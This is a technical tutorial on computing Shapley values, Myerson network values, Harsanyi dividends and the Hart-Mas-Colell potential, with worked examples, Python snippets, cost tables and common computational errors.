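# Computing Shapley-type values on networks with Harsanyi dividends and the potential

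## The games and values to be computed

Cooperative game theory studies players who can gain by working together, and one of its main questions is how they should split what they earn. The players may be people, firms, political parties or stretches of a toll road. The theory starts from a list of the amounts that each possible group could earn by itself, and mostly leaves out how the players bargain. A rule then turns the list into a payoff for each player. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Several related rules deal with players on a network, where some groups cannot work together because their members cannot communicate. Others deal with players who belong to blocs, such as industries or party alliances. All of these rules are short to write down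 but much harder to compute, because the list doubles in length with every extra player.

### Games, coalitions and worths

A game is a pair (N, v), where N is a finite set of n players and v is a function that assigns a real number v(S) to every subset S of N, with v(∅) = 0. Each subset S is called a coalition, v(S) is its worth, and N is the grand coalition. These games are called games with transferable utility, or TU-games, because the members of a coalition can divide its worth among themselves in any way. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) attributes this to the presence of money, which transfers payoff between players at a rate of one to one.

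The modeller has to choose how to define the worths, and careful computation cannot correct for bad ones. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(S) to be what S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. He warned that this number is too pessimistic if the other players could carry out their worst threats only by doing themselves real harm.

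A small game with three players will serve for most of the arithmetic. Write v(12) for the worth of the coalition of players 1 and 2, and so on. The worths are

- v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0
- v(12) = 60, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 0
- v(123) = 120

Player 1 might own a workshop in which players 2 and 3 can work. Nobody earns anything alone, and players 2 and 3 earn nothing together without player 1. All three together earn more than player 1 and one worker do.

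A subgame restricts a game to a smaller set of players, and every coalition of those players keeps its worth. In the example, removing player 3 leaves the subgame on players 1 and 2, with v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 60.

### The Shapley value

An equal split of the 120 would give each player 40, even though the other two can do nothing without player 1. The Shapley value is instead based on what each player adds. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, in random order, with all n! orders equally likely. On arrival, each player receives their marginal contribution, which is the worth of the coalition with them minus its worth just before they arrived. A player's Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all the orders.

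Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 330 | 240 | 150 |
| Average | **55** | **40** | **25** |

In the second row, player 1 arrives first and adds nothing. Player 3 then raises the worth from 0 to 30, and player 2 raises it to 120, a contribution of 90. Every row adds up to 120 because the contributions are the successive increases in worth from v(∅) to v(N). The row totals are therefore a good first check on a table computed by hand, since a row with a different total contains a mistake.

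The table also repeats itself. Player 1 comes last in two of the rows, finds players 2 and 3 already present both times, and adds 120 both times. The order in which the other two arrived makes no difference. So it is enough to go through the coalitions S that player i might find on arrival, and to weight each one by the share of orders in which it occurs. If S has s members, they can arrive in s! ways, and the players who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! ways. This gives the usual formula:

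φᵢ(v) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, including the empty one. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-player coalition and 1/3 for the coalition of the other two players. Player 1 gets 0/3 + 60/6 + 30/6 + 120/3 = 10 + 5 + 40 = 55, as before. Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018), in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, give both forms and call the one over coalitions computationally simpler. The difference is small with three players but large with twenty.

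Shapley's 1953 argument for the rule did not begin with orders of arrival. He listed properties that a fair rule should have and proved that exactly one rule has them all:

- **Efficiency:** the payoffs add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same payoff.
- **Additivity:** if a game is the sum of two games on the same players, each player's payoff is the sum of that player's payoffs in the two.
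- **Null-player property:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The name "efficiency" is a little misleading. Serrano points out that in some games the players would produce more in total by staying in separate groups, so forming the grand coalition is not economically efficient. The property requires only that the rule hand out exactly v(N). Serrano also thinks additivity has less to do with fairness than the other properties, and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. It does so by allowing one to split a game into easy pieces, find the value of each piece and add up the results.

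### Graphs and connected coalitions

A graph consists of nodes and links, and each link joins two nodes. Here the nodes are usually the players, and a link between two players means that they can communicate or trade directly. A player's degree is the number of links that player has. A path is a sequence of links that leads from one player to another. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting point without using any link or passing through any other player twice. A graph is connected if it has a path between every two players, and a connected graph without cycles is a tree. A tree on n players has n − 1 links.

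A connected coalition is one whose members can all reach one another by links inside the coalition. Suppose four players stand in a line, with links 12, 23 and 34. The coalition of 1 and 3 is not connected, because the path between them runs through player 2. The coalition of 1, 2 and 4 has two components, or maximal connected parts: players 1 and 2 together, and player 4 alone. Adding the link 14 turns the line into a cycle and makes the coalition of 1, 2 and 4 connected. The coalition of 1 and 3 is still not connected, because every path between them runs through player 2 or player 4.

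The choice of nodes also affects which methods apply. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) considers coalitions of road segments and links two segments when they share an endpoint. Three roads that meet at a single junction form a tree on the map but a triangle in the graph of segments, because each is adjacent to the other two. A faster method that works only on trees could therefore seem to apply from the road map but fail on the graph of segments, which the computation uses.

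Most network values follow the same two steps. The first step replaces v with a new game that reflects who can cooperate. In the usual version, a connected coalition keeps its worth, and any other coalition earns the sum of its components' worths. The second step takes the Shapley value of the new game. With the usual first step, the result is the Myerson value, which *Highway toll allocation problem revisited* (2025) calls the best-known single-valued solution for games on graphs.

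In an example from *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026), four political parties can communicate only in pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and each pair is worth 1/2 in the new game. Party 1 adds 1/2 if party 2 has already joined and nothing otherwise. Party 2 comes before party 1 in half of all orders, so party 1 gets 1/4, and by symmetry so do the others.

Whatever the network looks like, the second step is an ordinary Shapley computation, which can be computationally demanding. The first step adds some work because it requires finding the components of each coalition.

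### The cost of direct computation

There are two direct ways to compute a Shapley value. One is to list all n! orders of the players, and the other is to apply the formula to the worths of all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions.

| Players | Worths to find | Orders of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 2.7 × 10³² |

Listing every order of the players becomes impractical well before 20 players. At a million orders a second, 20 players would take about 77,000 years. The formula over coalitions is much faster because it sums only 2ⁿ⁻¹ differences for each player. The total is about ten million differences for 20 players and about 16 billion for 30, which a computer can manage if the worths are already in memory.

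The worths of coalitions are often not given, and finding even one can take substantial work. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the players are the input features of a predictive model, and the worth of a coalition is how well the model predicts from those features alone. The paper gives exact Shapley values only for datasets with few features. If each worth took one second to find, finding them all would take 12 days for a game with 20 players and 34 years for a game with 30. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025) similarly note that their exact method takes the whole game as input, which they consider unrealistic for large games.

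Any algorithm that computes the Shapley value exactly for arbitrary games must look up the worth of every coalition. *Local Shapley* (2026), a paper on data valuation, uses an argument that carries over easily. Suppose an algorithm never looks up the worth of some coalition S. If only that worth changes, the algorithm reads the same numbers and returns the same payoffs. But the correct payoffs have changed, because every worth enters the Shapley formula with a nonzero weight. In the three-player example, raising v(23) from 0 to 6 moves the Shapley value from (55, 40, 25) to (53, 41, 26), so an algorithm that skipped v(23) would be wrong about at least one of the two games.

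The games that people want to solve are rarely so arbitrary. Shapley gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and n − 1 peasants who own no land. With k peasants working, the crop is worth f(k), and a coalition without the landlord earns nothing. The landlord's contribution depends only on how many peasants have already arrived. If the landlord comes in position k, it is f(k − 1), so the landlord's Shapley value is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1). Suppose there are 29 peasants and each adds 10 to the value of the crop. The landlord gets the average of 0, 10, 20, …, 290, which is 145, and the peasants share the other 145 equally, at 5 each. This game has 30 players and more than a billion coalitions, but solving it takes only the 30 numbers f(0), f(1), …, f(29).

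Few networks are that symmetric, but many have other structure that can be used in two general ways. One is to split the game into simple pieces whose sizes are the Harsanyi dividends. The other is to find the potential, a number assigned to each game such that a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the number falls when that player leaves. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (Aleandri, Ciardiello and Di Liddo, 2025) applies both methods to a network of ten firms that license technology to one another. The first method is quick when nearly all the dividends are zero, and the second is quick when there is a usable formula for the potential. Neither helps with an arbitrary n-player game, which can have 2ⁿ − 1 nonzero dividends and whose potential depends on the worth of every coalition.

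## Computing the Shapley value from Harsanyi dividends

The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition T, written Δ(T), is the part of its worth that the members create together and that no smaller group among them creates. If two players earn 10 each alone and 25 together, the pair has a dividend of 5. Computing the Shapley value from dividends takes three steps:

1. Find the dividend of every coalition. A single player's dividend is the player's own worth. For a larger coalition T, subtract from v(T) the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside T.
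2. Divide each dividend by the number of players in the coalition.
3. For each player, add up the shares from every coalition that contains the player.

In the three-player workshop game, single players earn nothing, so each pair's dividend equals its worth. The grand coalition's dividend is 120 − 60 − 30 − 0 = 30.

| Coalition | Worth | Dividend | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
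| 12 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | |
| 13 | 30 | 30 | 15 | | 15 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 123 | 120 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum | | 120 | **55** | **40** | **25** |

These payoffs match those from the six orders of arrival. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, credits Shapley's 1953 paper with the decomposition behind this procedure. He credits John Harsanyi with introducing dividends in 1959 and showing that dividing them equally gives the Shapley value.

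### Splitting a game into unanimity games

For any coalition T, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other. With three players, u₁₂ is worth 1 to the coalitions 12 and 123 and nothing to the rest. Shapley's decomposition theorem states that every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games, in exactly one way:

v = Σ Δ(T) u_T

The sum runs over all non-empty coalitions T, and the coefficients are the dividends. The workshop game is 60u₁₂ + 30u₁₃ + 30u₁₂₃. In u_T a coalition S earns something only if T lies inside S, so the worth of S is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions inside it:

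v(S) = Σ Δ(T), summed over T ⊆ S

A game on n players is a list of 2ⁿ − 1 worths. Such lists can be added together and multiplied by numbers, so the games form a vector space of dimension 2ⁿ − 1, as Tanino (2006) notes in *On Dividends for Cooperative Games*. There are also 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition. To prove the theorem's claim that they form a basis, it is therefore enough to show that they are linearly independent, meaning that a combination of them equals the zero game only if all its coefficients are zero.

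In *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, Airiau proves independence by contradiction. Suppose a combination with at least one nonzero coefficient equals the zero game. Among the coalitions with nonzero coefficients, there is a coalition T that contains none of the others. The worth of T in the combination is the sum of the coefficients of T and all coalitions inside it. Only T's own coefficient is nonzero, so T has a nonzero worth, which is impossible in the zero game.

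*Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) lists the unit games as another basis besides the unanimity games. Each unit game is worth 1 to one coalition and 0 to every other coalition, including larger ones. The coefficients of v in this basis are its worths, so they need no computation, but a unit game is harder to share out than a unanimity game. In the three-player unit game of the coalition 12, the worth drops from 1 to 0 when player 3 joins, and the Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). The coefficients in the unanimity basis take more work to compute, but sharing out each unanimity game then takes almost no work.

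### Why the members share a dividend equally

Three of Shapley's properties determine the Shapley value of u_T. A player outside T adds nothing to any coalition, so that player gets nothing by the null-player property. Any two members of T are symmetric, because a coalition that lacks both still earns nothing when only one of them joins. All members of T therefore get the same payoff. The payoffs add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of players in T.

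The same argument gives each member Δ(T)/|T| in the game Δ(T)u_T. Since v is the sum of these games, additivity gives

φᵢ(v) = Σ Δ(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i

Averaging over the orders of arrival gives the same formula without using the four properties. A player's marginal contribution on arrival is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions that the player completes. All of Δ(T) therefore goes to the member of T who arrives last, and each member is last in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders. In the workshop game, if the players arrive in the order 1, 3, 2, player 3 completes the coalition 13 and adds 30. Player 2 then completes 12 and 123 and adds 60 + 30 = 90.

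### The recursion and the signed sum

Step 1 of the procedure is a recursion:

Δ(T) = v(T) − Σ Δ(R), summed over all non-empty R inside T other than T itself

It works upwards from single players, since each dividend depends on those of the smaller coalitions. If only one dividend is of interest, there is a formula that goes straight to it from the worths:

Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S), summed over S ⊆ T

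The worth of T itself has a plus sign. The worths of coalitions with one member of T missing have a minus sign, those with two missing have a plus sign, and so on. For pairs and triples this gives

- Δ(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2)
- Δ(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3)

To show that the signed sum equals Δ(T), we can write each v(S) in it as the sum of the dividends inside S. Each Δ(R) then appears once for every coalition S that contains R and lies inside T. If R is T itself, Δ(R) appears once, with a plus sign. If R is smaller, some player j belongs to T but not to R, and the coalitions S between R and T form pairs that differ only in whether j is a member. The two coalitions in each pair have opposite signs, so all appearances of Δ(R) cancel, leaving only Δ(T).

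This is a case of Möbius inversion, a general way of undoing sums over smaller elements of an ordered set. The terminology is inconsistent, which can mislead anyone who uses existing software. Tanino calls the dividends the Möbius transform of v. In *Fourier Meets Möbius* (2006), Björklund, Husfeldt and colleagues use the same name for the plain sum over subsets, which turns dividends back into worths, and call the signed sum the inversion. Other computer scientists call the plain sum the zeta transform. One can check a library function by giving it the worths of u₁₂. If it computes dividends, it will return 1 for the coalition 12 and 0 for every other.

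### The cost of finding all the dividends

Computing the signed sum separately for every coalition takes about 3ⁿ steps. There is one step for each pair of coalitions S ⊆ T, and each player can be in S, in T but not in S, or outside T. Applying the recursion directly takes about as long.

The fast subset transform is a faster method that reuses intermediate results across coalitions. It starts with the list of worths and makes one pass through it for each player. For every coalition that contains player j, the pass for j subtracts the current entry for the same coalition without j from the coalition's own entry. After the last pass, the list holds the dividends. In the workshop game, only the entry for 123 changes. The pass for player 1 subtracts the entry for 23, which leaves 120 − 0 = 120. The pass for player 2 subtracts the entry for 13, which gives 120 − 30 = 90, and the pass for player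 3 subtracts the entry for 12, which gives 90 − 60 = 30.

The program is a few lines long. It numbers the players from 0 and the coalitions from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, so that the binary digits of a coalition's number show which players are in it.

```python
d = list(v)                     # v[S] is the worth of coalition S, v[0] = 0
for j in range(n):
    for S in range(2**n):
        if S & (1 << j):        # player j is in S
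            d[S] -= d[S ^ (1 << j)]
```

It is safe to overwrite the list because a pass for player j never changes an entry for a coalition without j. Björklund and colleagues describe the method as folklore, credit Kennes with a formal treatment of it, and trace its core to an older algorithm by Yates. The number of operations is of order n·2ⁿ, against 3ⁿ for the direct computation, as Koivisto and Röyskö (2020) also state in *Fast Multi-Subset Transform and Weighted Sums Over Acyclic Digraphs*. More exactly, each pass makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions:

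| Players | Terms in separate signed sums | Subtractions in the fast transform |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 5,120 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 10.5 million |
| 30 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | about 16 billion |

The last column also gives the number of differences in the usual Shapley formula over coalitions. So dividends save no time for a game with no known structure. They take slightly longer, because one still has to divide them among the players after computing them.

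Möbius inversion also works on structures other than the family of all subsets. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) extends both dividends and Shapley values to weighted directed acyclic multigraphs, which are networks of one-way links that never lead back to the same node. Its method computes all the Shapley values in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. If the nodes are the 2ⁿ coalitions of an ordinary game, this bound is proportional to 4ⁿ, so the fast subset transform is a much better choice.

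Rounding errors can become large when there are many players. The dividend of a 20-player coalition is a signed sum of about a million worths. If each worth is rounded to six decimal places, the dividend could be off by as much as 0.5. The payoffs are much more accurate, because most of these errors cancel when one adds up the shares. But it may be impossible to tell from the computed dividends which are really zero. Storing the worths exactly, as integers or fractions, avoids the problem.

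### Games with simple dividends

Dividends are useful mainly because in many games nearly all of them are zero, and one can often tell which ones from the game's description. In the game of the landlord and 29 peasants, only the 29 pairs of the landlord and one peasant have nonzero dividends, of 10 each. Splitting each dividend equally within its pair gives the same payoffs as before, 5 to each peasant and 145 to the landlord. We can avoid going through the billion coalitions only because we know in advance which dividends are zero.

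Dehez gives two rules for finding zero dividends. A player is a null player exactly when every coalition that contains the player has a zero dividend. If player j adds nothing to any coalition without player i, then every coalition that contains j but not i has a zero dividend. In the workshop game, players 2 and 3 each add nothing to a coalition without player 1, so Δ(23) is zero. Tanino adds that if worths depend only on coalition size, so do the dividends. Such a game has at most n different dividends to compute.

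*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* deals with a game that has many players but only small dividends.

The players in this 2016 paper are random quantities, such as the yearly losses of an insurer's branches, and the worth of a coalition is the variance of its total. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, so a single player's dividend is its variance, a pair's dividend is twice its covariance, and all larger coalitions have a dividend of zero. Suppose three branches have variances 10, 8 and 6, and the covariance is 2 for branches 1 and 2, −3 for branches 1 and 3, and 0 for branches 2 and 3. The Shapley value splits each pair's dividend equally, so branch 1 gets 10 + 2 − 3 = 9, branch 2 gets 10 and branch 3 gets 3, out of a total variance of 22. With 30 branches, there are 465 dividends to find instead of more than a billion.

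A simple change to the game can remove this structure. If the worth is the standard deviation instead of the variance, the larger coalitions no longer have zero dividends in general. The same paper reports no known exact polynomial-time algorithm for that game.

Dividends can also be useful when none of them is zero. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) studies product games, in which each player i has a number aᵢ and a coalition is worth the product of its members' numbers minus 1. The dividend of a coalition is then the product of its members' numbers bᵢ = aᵢ − 1, so n numbers determine all 2ⁿ − 1 dividends. Since 1/|T| is the integral of x^(|T|−1) from 0 to 1, the Shapley value of player i is bᵢ times the integral from 0 to 1 of the product of (1 + bⱼx) over the other players j. With a = (2, 1.5, 1.2), player 1 gets the integral of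 (1 + 0.5x)(1 + 0.2x), which is about 1.383 out of a total of 2.6. The paper's method computes all n payoffs in about n² steps.

Network games can start with few nonzero dividends and gain many more as links are added, which is why Aleandri and colleagues found the technique harder to use on their licensing network.

### Checks and common errors

The dividends must add up to v(N), and so must the payoffs. If the dividends come from the recursion, neither check catches an error in an earlier dividend, because the last step sets Δ(N) to whatever is missing from v(N). For example, if someone writes Δ(12) = 50 in the workshop game instead of 60, the recursion gives Δ(123) = 40. The dividends still add up to 120, and so do the payoffs, which are about (53.3, 38.3, 28.3). A better check is to rebuild the worths of a few smaller coalitions from the dividends. Here, coalition 12 would come out at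 50 instead of 60. One can also compute Δ(N) again by the signed sum.

A common sign error is to use (−1)^|S| in place of (−1)^(|T|−|S|). This reverses the sign of the dividend of every coalition with an odd number of members and leaves the others unchanged. In the workshop game, Δ(123) becomes −30, and the dividends add up to 60 instead of 120.

Missed subsets are harder to notice in examples where single players earn nothing. Suppose each player in the workshop game also earns 10 alone and brings that 10 to any coalition. The pairs are now worth 80, 50 and 20, and the grand coalition is worth 150. Its correct dividend is still 30, because 150 − 80 − 50 − 20 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Leaving out the single-player terms gives 0. Using the recursion but subtracting the worths of all smaller coalitions instead of their dividends gives −30. The original game is a poor test for a new program because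 all three calculations give 30.

A correctly computed dividend can be negative. Suppose any one of three mechanics can do a job worth 60, so every non-empty coalition is worth 60. Each mechanic alone has a dividend of 60. Each pair has a dividend of 60 − 120 = −60, because the two single dividends count the same job twice. The three together have a dividend of 60 − 180 + 180 = 60. Each mechanic's Shapley value is 60 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 20, as symmetry requires. In a three-player game where single players earn nothing, Δ(123) is negative exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to more than v(123). If v(23) in the workshop game were 36, the pairs would add up to 126, Δ(123) would be −6, and the Shapley value would be (43, 46, 31).

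### Other ways of sharing the dividends

Once the dividends are known, trying other rules takes little extra computation. A Harsanyi solution gives each member of a coalition a fixed share of its dividend. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1 within each coalition, but they need not be equal. Van den Brink, van der Laan and Pruzhansky (2010), in *Harsanyi power solutions for graph-restricted games*, point out that every such rule is efficient, because the dividends add up to v(N) and the rule distributes every dividend in full. The Shapley value is the Harsanyi solution with equal shares.

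A weighted Shapley value is one way to divide the dividends unequally. Each player has a positive weight, and each coalition's dividend is divided among its members in proportion to their weights. If player 1 in the workshop game has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, player 1 gets 40 of the 60 for coalition 12, 20 of the 30 for coalition 13, and 15 of the 30 for all three players. The payoffs are (75, 27.5, 17.5).

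The signs of the dividends matter more for these rules than for the Shapley value alone. If no dividend is negative, every Harsanyi solution gives each coalition S at least its worth. The members of S together receive all the dividends of coalitions inside S, which add up to v(S), and their shares of other dividends cannot be negative. The payoffs are therefore in the core, the set of payoffs that add up to v(N) and give no coalition a reason to leave. If some dividends are negative, a Harsanyi solution can give a player less than the player would earn alone. In the version of the workshop game with v(23) = 36, a rule could give the dividend of coalition 13 to player 1, the dividend of 23 to player 2, and the dividend of 123 to player 3. Player 3 would then get −6, compared with 0 for working alone.

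The Banzhaf value uses the same dividends but is not a Harsanyi solution. It averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players with equal weight, so each member of T gets Δ(T)/2^(|T|−1). In the original workshop game this gives (52.5, 37.5, 22.5), which adds up to 112.5 because the three members of the grand coalition each get only a quarter of its dividend. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) notes that any rule that averages marginal contributions with fixed weights is a weighted sum of dividends. If only single players have nonzero dividends, all the rules in that class give each player v(i).

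## Computing the Shapley value from the potential

One simple rule would give each player their marginal contribution to the grand coalition, which is the amount it would lose without them. In the workshop game, player 1 would get 120 − 0 = 120, player 2 would get 120 − 30 = 90, and player 3 would get 120 − 60 = 60. These payoffs add up to 270, but there is only 120 to share. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes payment by marginal contribution as a long-standing principle in economics and notes that the payments generally do not add up to v(N).

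The remedy is to set each player's payoff to the decrease in the game's potential, instead of its worth, when that player leaves. Hart and Mas-Colell presented this approach in *The Potential of the Shapley Value* (1988). In *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), they proved that there is only one way to choose the potentials so that the payoffs always add up to v(N), and that these payoffs are the Shapley value.

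### The definition and the recursion

Write N∖i for the set of all players except i, and P(S) for the potential of the subgame on the coalition S. The potential of the whole game is then P(N). The definition has two conditions. The first is that P(∅) = 0, and the second is that in every game

Σ [P(N) − P(N∖i)] = v(N), summed over all players i

Since P(N) appears n times in this sum, we can solve for it:

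P(N) = [v(N) + Σ P(N∖i)] / n

This recursion proves that exactly one potential exists. Starting from P(∅) = 0, it gives one number for each player, then one for each pair, and so on up to N. These numbers meet the second condition because the recursion is the same equation rearranged. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, points out that finding a game's potential requires applying the condition only to that game and its subgames. Shapley's additivity property, by contrast, compares the game with other games on the same players.

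In the workshop game, the recursion gives these potentials:

| Coalition | Worth | Calculation | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | 0 | 0/1 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | (60 + 0 + 0)/2 | 30 |
| 13 | 30 | (30 + 0 + 0)/2 | 15 |
| 23 | 0 | (0 + 0 + 0)/2 | 0 |
| 123 | 120 | (120 + 30 + 15 + 0)/3 | 55 |

To find a player's payoff, subtract the potential of the coalition that remains when the player leaves:

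- Player 1 gets P(123) − P(23) = 55 − 0 = **55**.
- Player 2 gets P(123) − P(13) = 55 − 15 = **40**.
- Player 3 gets P(123) − P(12) = 55 − 30 = **25**.

### Why the differences are the Shapley value

To prove this, let Q(S) be the sum of Δ(T)/|T| over all non-empty coalitions T inside a coalition S. When player i leaves the game, the dividends of the remaining coalitions stay the same, because Δ(T) depends only on the worths of T and its subsets. So Q(N) − Q(N∖i) is the sum of Δ(T)/|T| over the coalitions T that contain i, which is player i's Shapley value.

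Shapley values add up to the worth of the grand coalition, in this game and in each of its subgames. So Q meets both conditions in the definition of the potential. Since only one function does, Q is the potential:

P(N) = Σ Δ(T)/|T|, summed over all non-empty T ⊆ N

Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, also give this formula, in which the potential is the sum of each coalition's dividend divided by its number of members. In the workshop game it is 60/2 + 30/2 + 0/2 + 30/3 = 55.

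There is also a formula that uses the worths directly. If s is the number of players in S, then

P(N) = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × v(S), summed over all non-empty S ⊆ N

To prove it, we subtract the corresponding sum for N∖i. A coalition that contains i appears only in the first sum, with weight (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. A nonempty coalition without i appears in both sums, and the difference between its two weights is −s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. These are the weights of v(S) in the Shapley formula for player i. The differences are therefore the Shapley value, and uniqueness again shows that the sum is the potential.

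The formula is easier to remember as the average worth of the coalitions of each size, divided by that size and summed over all sizes. The two forms are equal because there are n!/[s!(n − s)!] coalitions of size s, and the weight of each is 1/s divided by that number. In the workshop game the average worths are 0 for single players, 30 for pairs and 120 for the grand coalition, so P(123) = 0/1 + 30/2 + 120/3 = 55.

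The potential is also the expected total worth of the groups when the players are divided at random as follows. The players enter one at a time, and the k-th player starts a new group with probability 1/k and otherwise joins the group of an earlier player chosen at random. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) credits this result to a 2014 paper by Casajus. In the workshop game, all three players end up together with probability 1/3, and each of the other four divisions has probability 1/6, so the expected total is 120/3 + 60/6 + 30/6 + 0 + 0 = 55.

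### The cost of the recursion

A program for the recursion can number the coalitions by their binary digits, as in the program for the dividends:

```python
P = [0] * 2**n                  # P[S] is the potential of the subgame on S
for S in range(1, 2**n):
    members = [i for i in range(n) if S & (1 << i)]
    P[S] = (v[S] + sum(P[S ^ (1 << i)] for i in members)) / len(members)

full = 2**n - 1
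payoff = [P[full] - P[full ^ (1 << i)] for i in range(n)]
```

Removing a player always lowers a coalition's number, so the program has already found the potentials it needs at each step.

The potential saves no time by itself, because the recursion still visits every non-empty coalition and makes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ additions, as many as the subtractions in the fast subset transform. However, the finished table also gives the Shapley values of every subgame, because the payoff of player i in the subgame on S is P(S) − P(S∖i). This is useful for finding how the payoffs would change if several players left.

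As with the dividends, the payoffs can have the right total even after an earlier mistake. Suppose someone forgets to divide by 2 and writes P(12) = 60. The next step gives P(123) = (120 + 60 + 15)/3 = 65, and the payoffs are 65, 50 and 5, which still add up to 120. Computing P(123) again from the worths would reveal the mistake, because it gives 55. Checking the subgame on 12 would also reveal it, because the wrong potential gives each player 60 although the pair earns only 60 in total.

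### Guessing a formula and proving it

The potential saves work when there is a short formula for it. One way to find such a formula is to guess it from small cases:

1. Use the recursion to compute the potentials of some small coalitions.
2. Look for a formula for P(T) that fits them and gives P(∅) = 0.
3. Check that Σ [P(T) − P(T∖i)], summed over the members i of T, equals v(T) for every non-empty coalition T.
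4. Subtract P(N∖i) from P(N) to get each player's payoff.

Suppose one seller has a painting and several buyers want it. A sale to any buyer creates a gain of 60, and there is only one painting to sell. A coalition is therefore worth 60 if it contains the seller and at least one buyer, and 0 otherwise. Coalitions without the seller have a potential of 0, and so does the seller alone. For the seller with one, two, three and four buyers, the recursion gives

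- (60 + 0 + 0)/2 = 30
- (60 + 2 × 30 + 0)/3 = 40
- (60 + 3 × 40 + 0)/4 = 45
- (60 + 4 × 45 + 0)/5 = 48

These are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 of 60, so a natural guess for the seller and k buyers is P = 60k/(k + 1).

We first check the guess for a coalition of the seller and k buyers, where k ≥ 1. If the seller leaves, the potential falls to 0, so the seller's marginal contribution is 60k/(k + 1). If a buyer leaves, the potential falls by 60k/(k + 1) − 60(k − 1)/k = 60/[k(k + 1)]. The k buyers' contributions sum to 60/(k + 1), and adding the seller's gives 60, as required. The condition also holds for the seller alone and for any group of buyers without the seller, because all their potentials and worths are 0.

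With 29 buyers, the seller gets 60 × 29/30 = 58 and each buyer gets 60/(29 × 30), or about 0.069. The landlord formula also gives the seller 58, as the average of one 0 and twenty-nine 60s. Dividends would be a poor choice here, because more than 500 million coalitions contain the seller and at least one buyer, and each has a dividend of 60 or −60.

Subtracting rounded potentials can also give inaccurate payoffs, as the buyers' case shows. Without one buyer, the potential is about 57.93. Rounding both potentials to one decimal place gives a buyer 58.0 − 57.9 = 0.1, almost 50% more than the correct payoff. It is better to simplify the difference algebraically before putting in numbers.

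Dividends can suggest a formula as well. Suppose only single players and pairs have nonzero dividends, as in the game of insurance branches whose worths are variances. The potential then contains each single player's dividend in full and half of each pair's dividend. Since v(T) contains all these dividends in full,

P(T) = [v(T) + Σ v(i)] / 2, summed over the members i of T

Subtracting gives player i a payoff of [v(N) − v(N∖i) + v(i)]/2, the average of what the player adds by arriving last and by arriving first. In the earlier example, the variance is 22 for all three branches, 14 without branch 1, and 10 for branch 1 alone. Branch 1 therefore gets (22 − 14 + 10)/2 = 9, as before. With 30 branches, computing every payoff this way takes 61 worths, compared with 465 dividends.

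Aleandri and colleagues use the same approach for their licensing network. They define a candidate function for every coalition of firms, prove that it gives the potential, and find each firm's payoff by subtraction. Their function contains harmonic sums of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

### Why every coalition needs checking

Step 3 is a complete proof because the potential is unique. A function that is 0 for the empty coalition and passes the check for every other coalition satisfies the same recursion as P, so it must be P.

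Checking only the grand coalition does not show that a guessed potential is correct. In the workshop game, suppose the guess is 0 for single players, 15 for every pair and 55 for all three players. The marginal contributions to the grand coalition are then 40 each and add up to its worth of 120. The potential of the grand coalition is also correct, but the payoffs should be 55, 40 and 25. Checking the coalition 12 reveals the mistake, because the marginal contributions there add up to 15 + 15 = 30, while the worth is 60.

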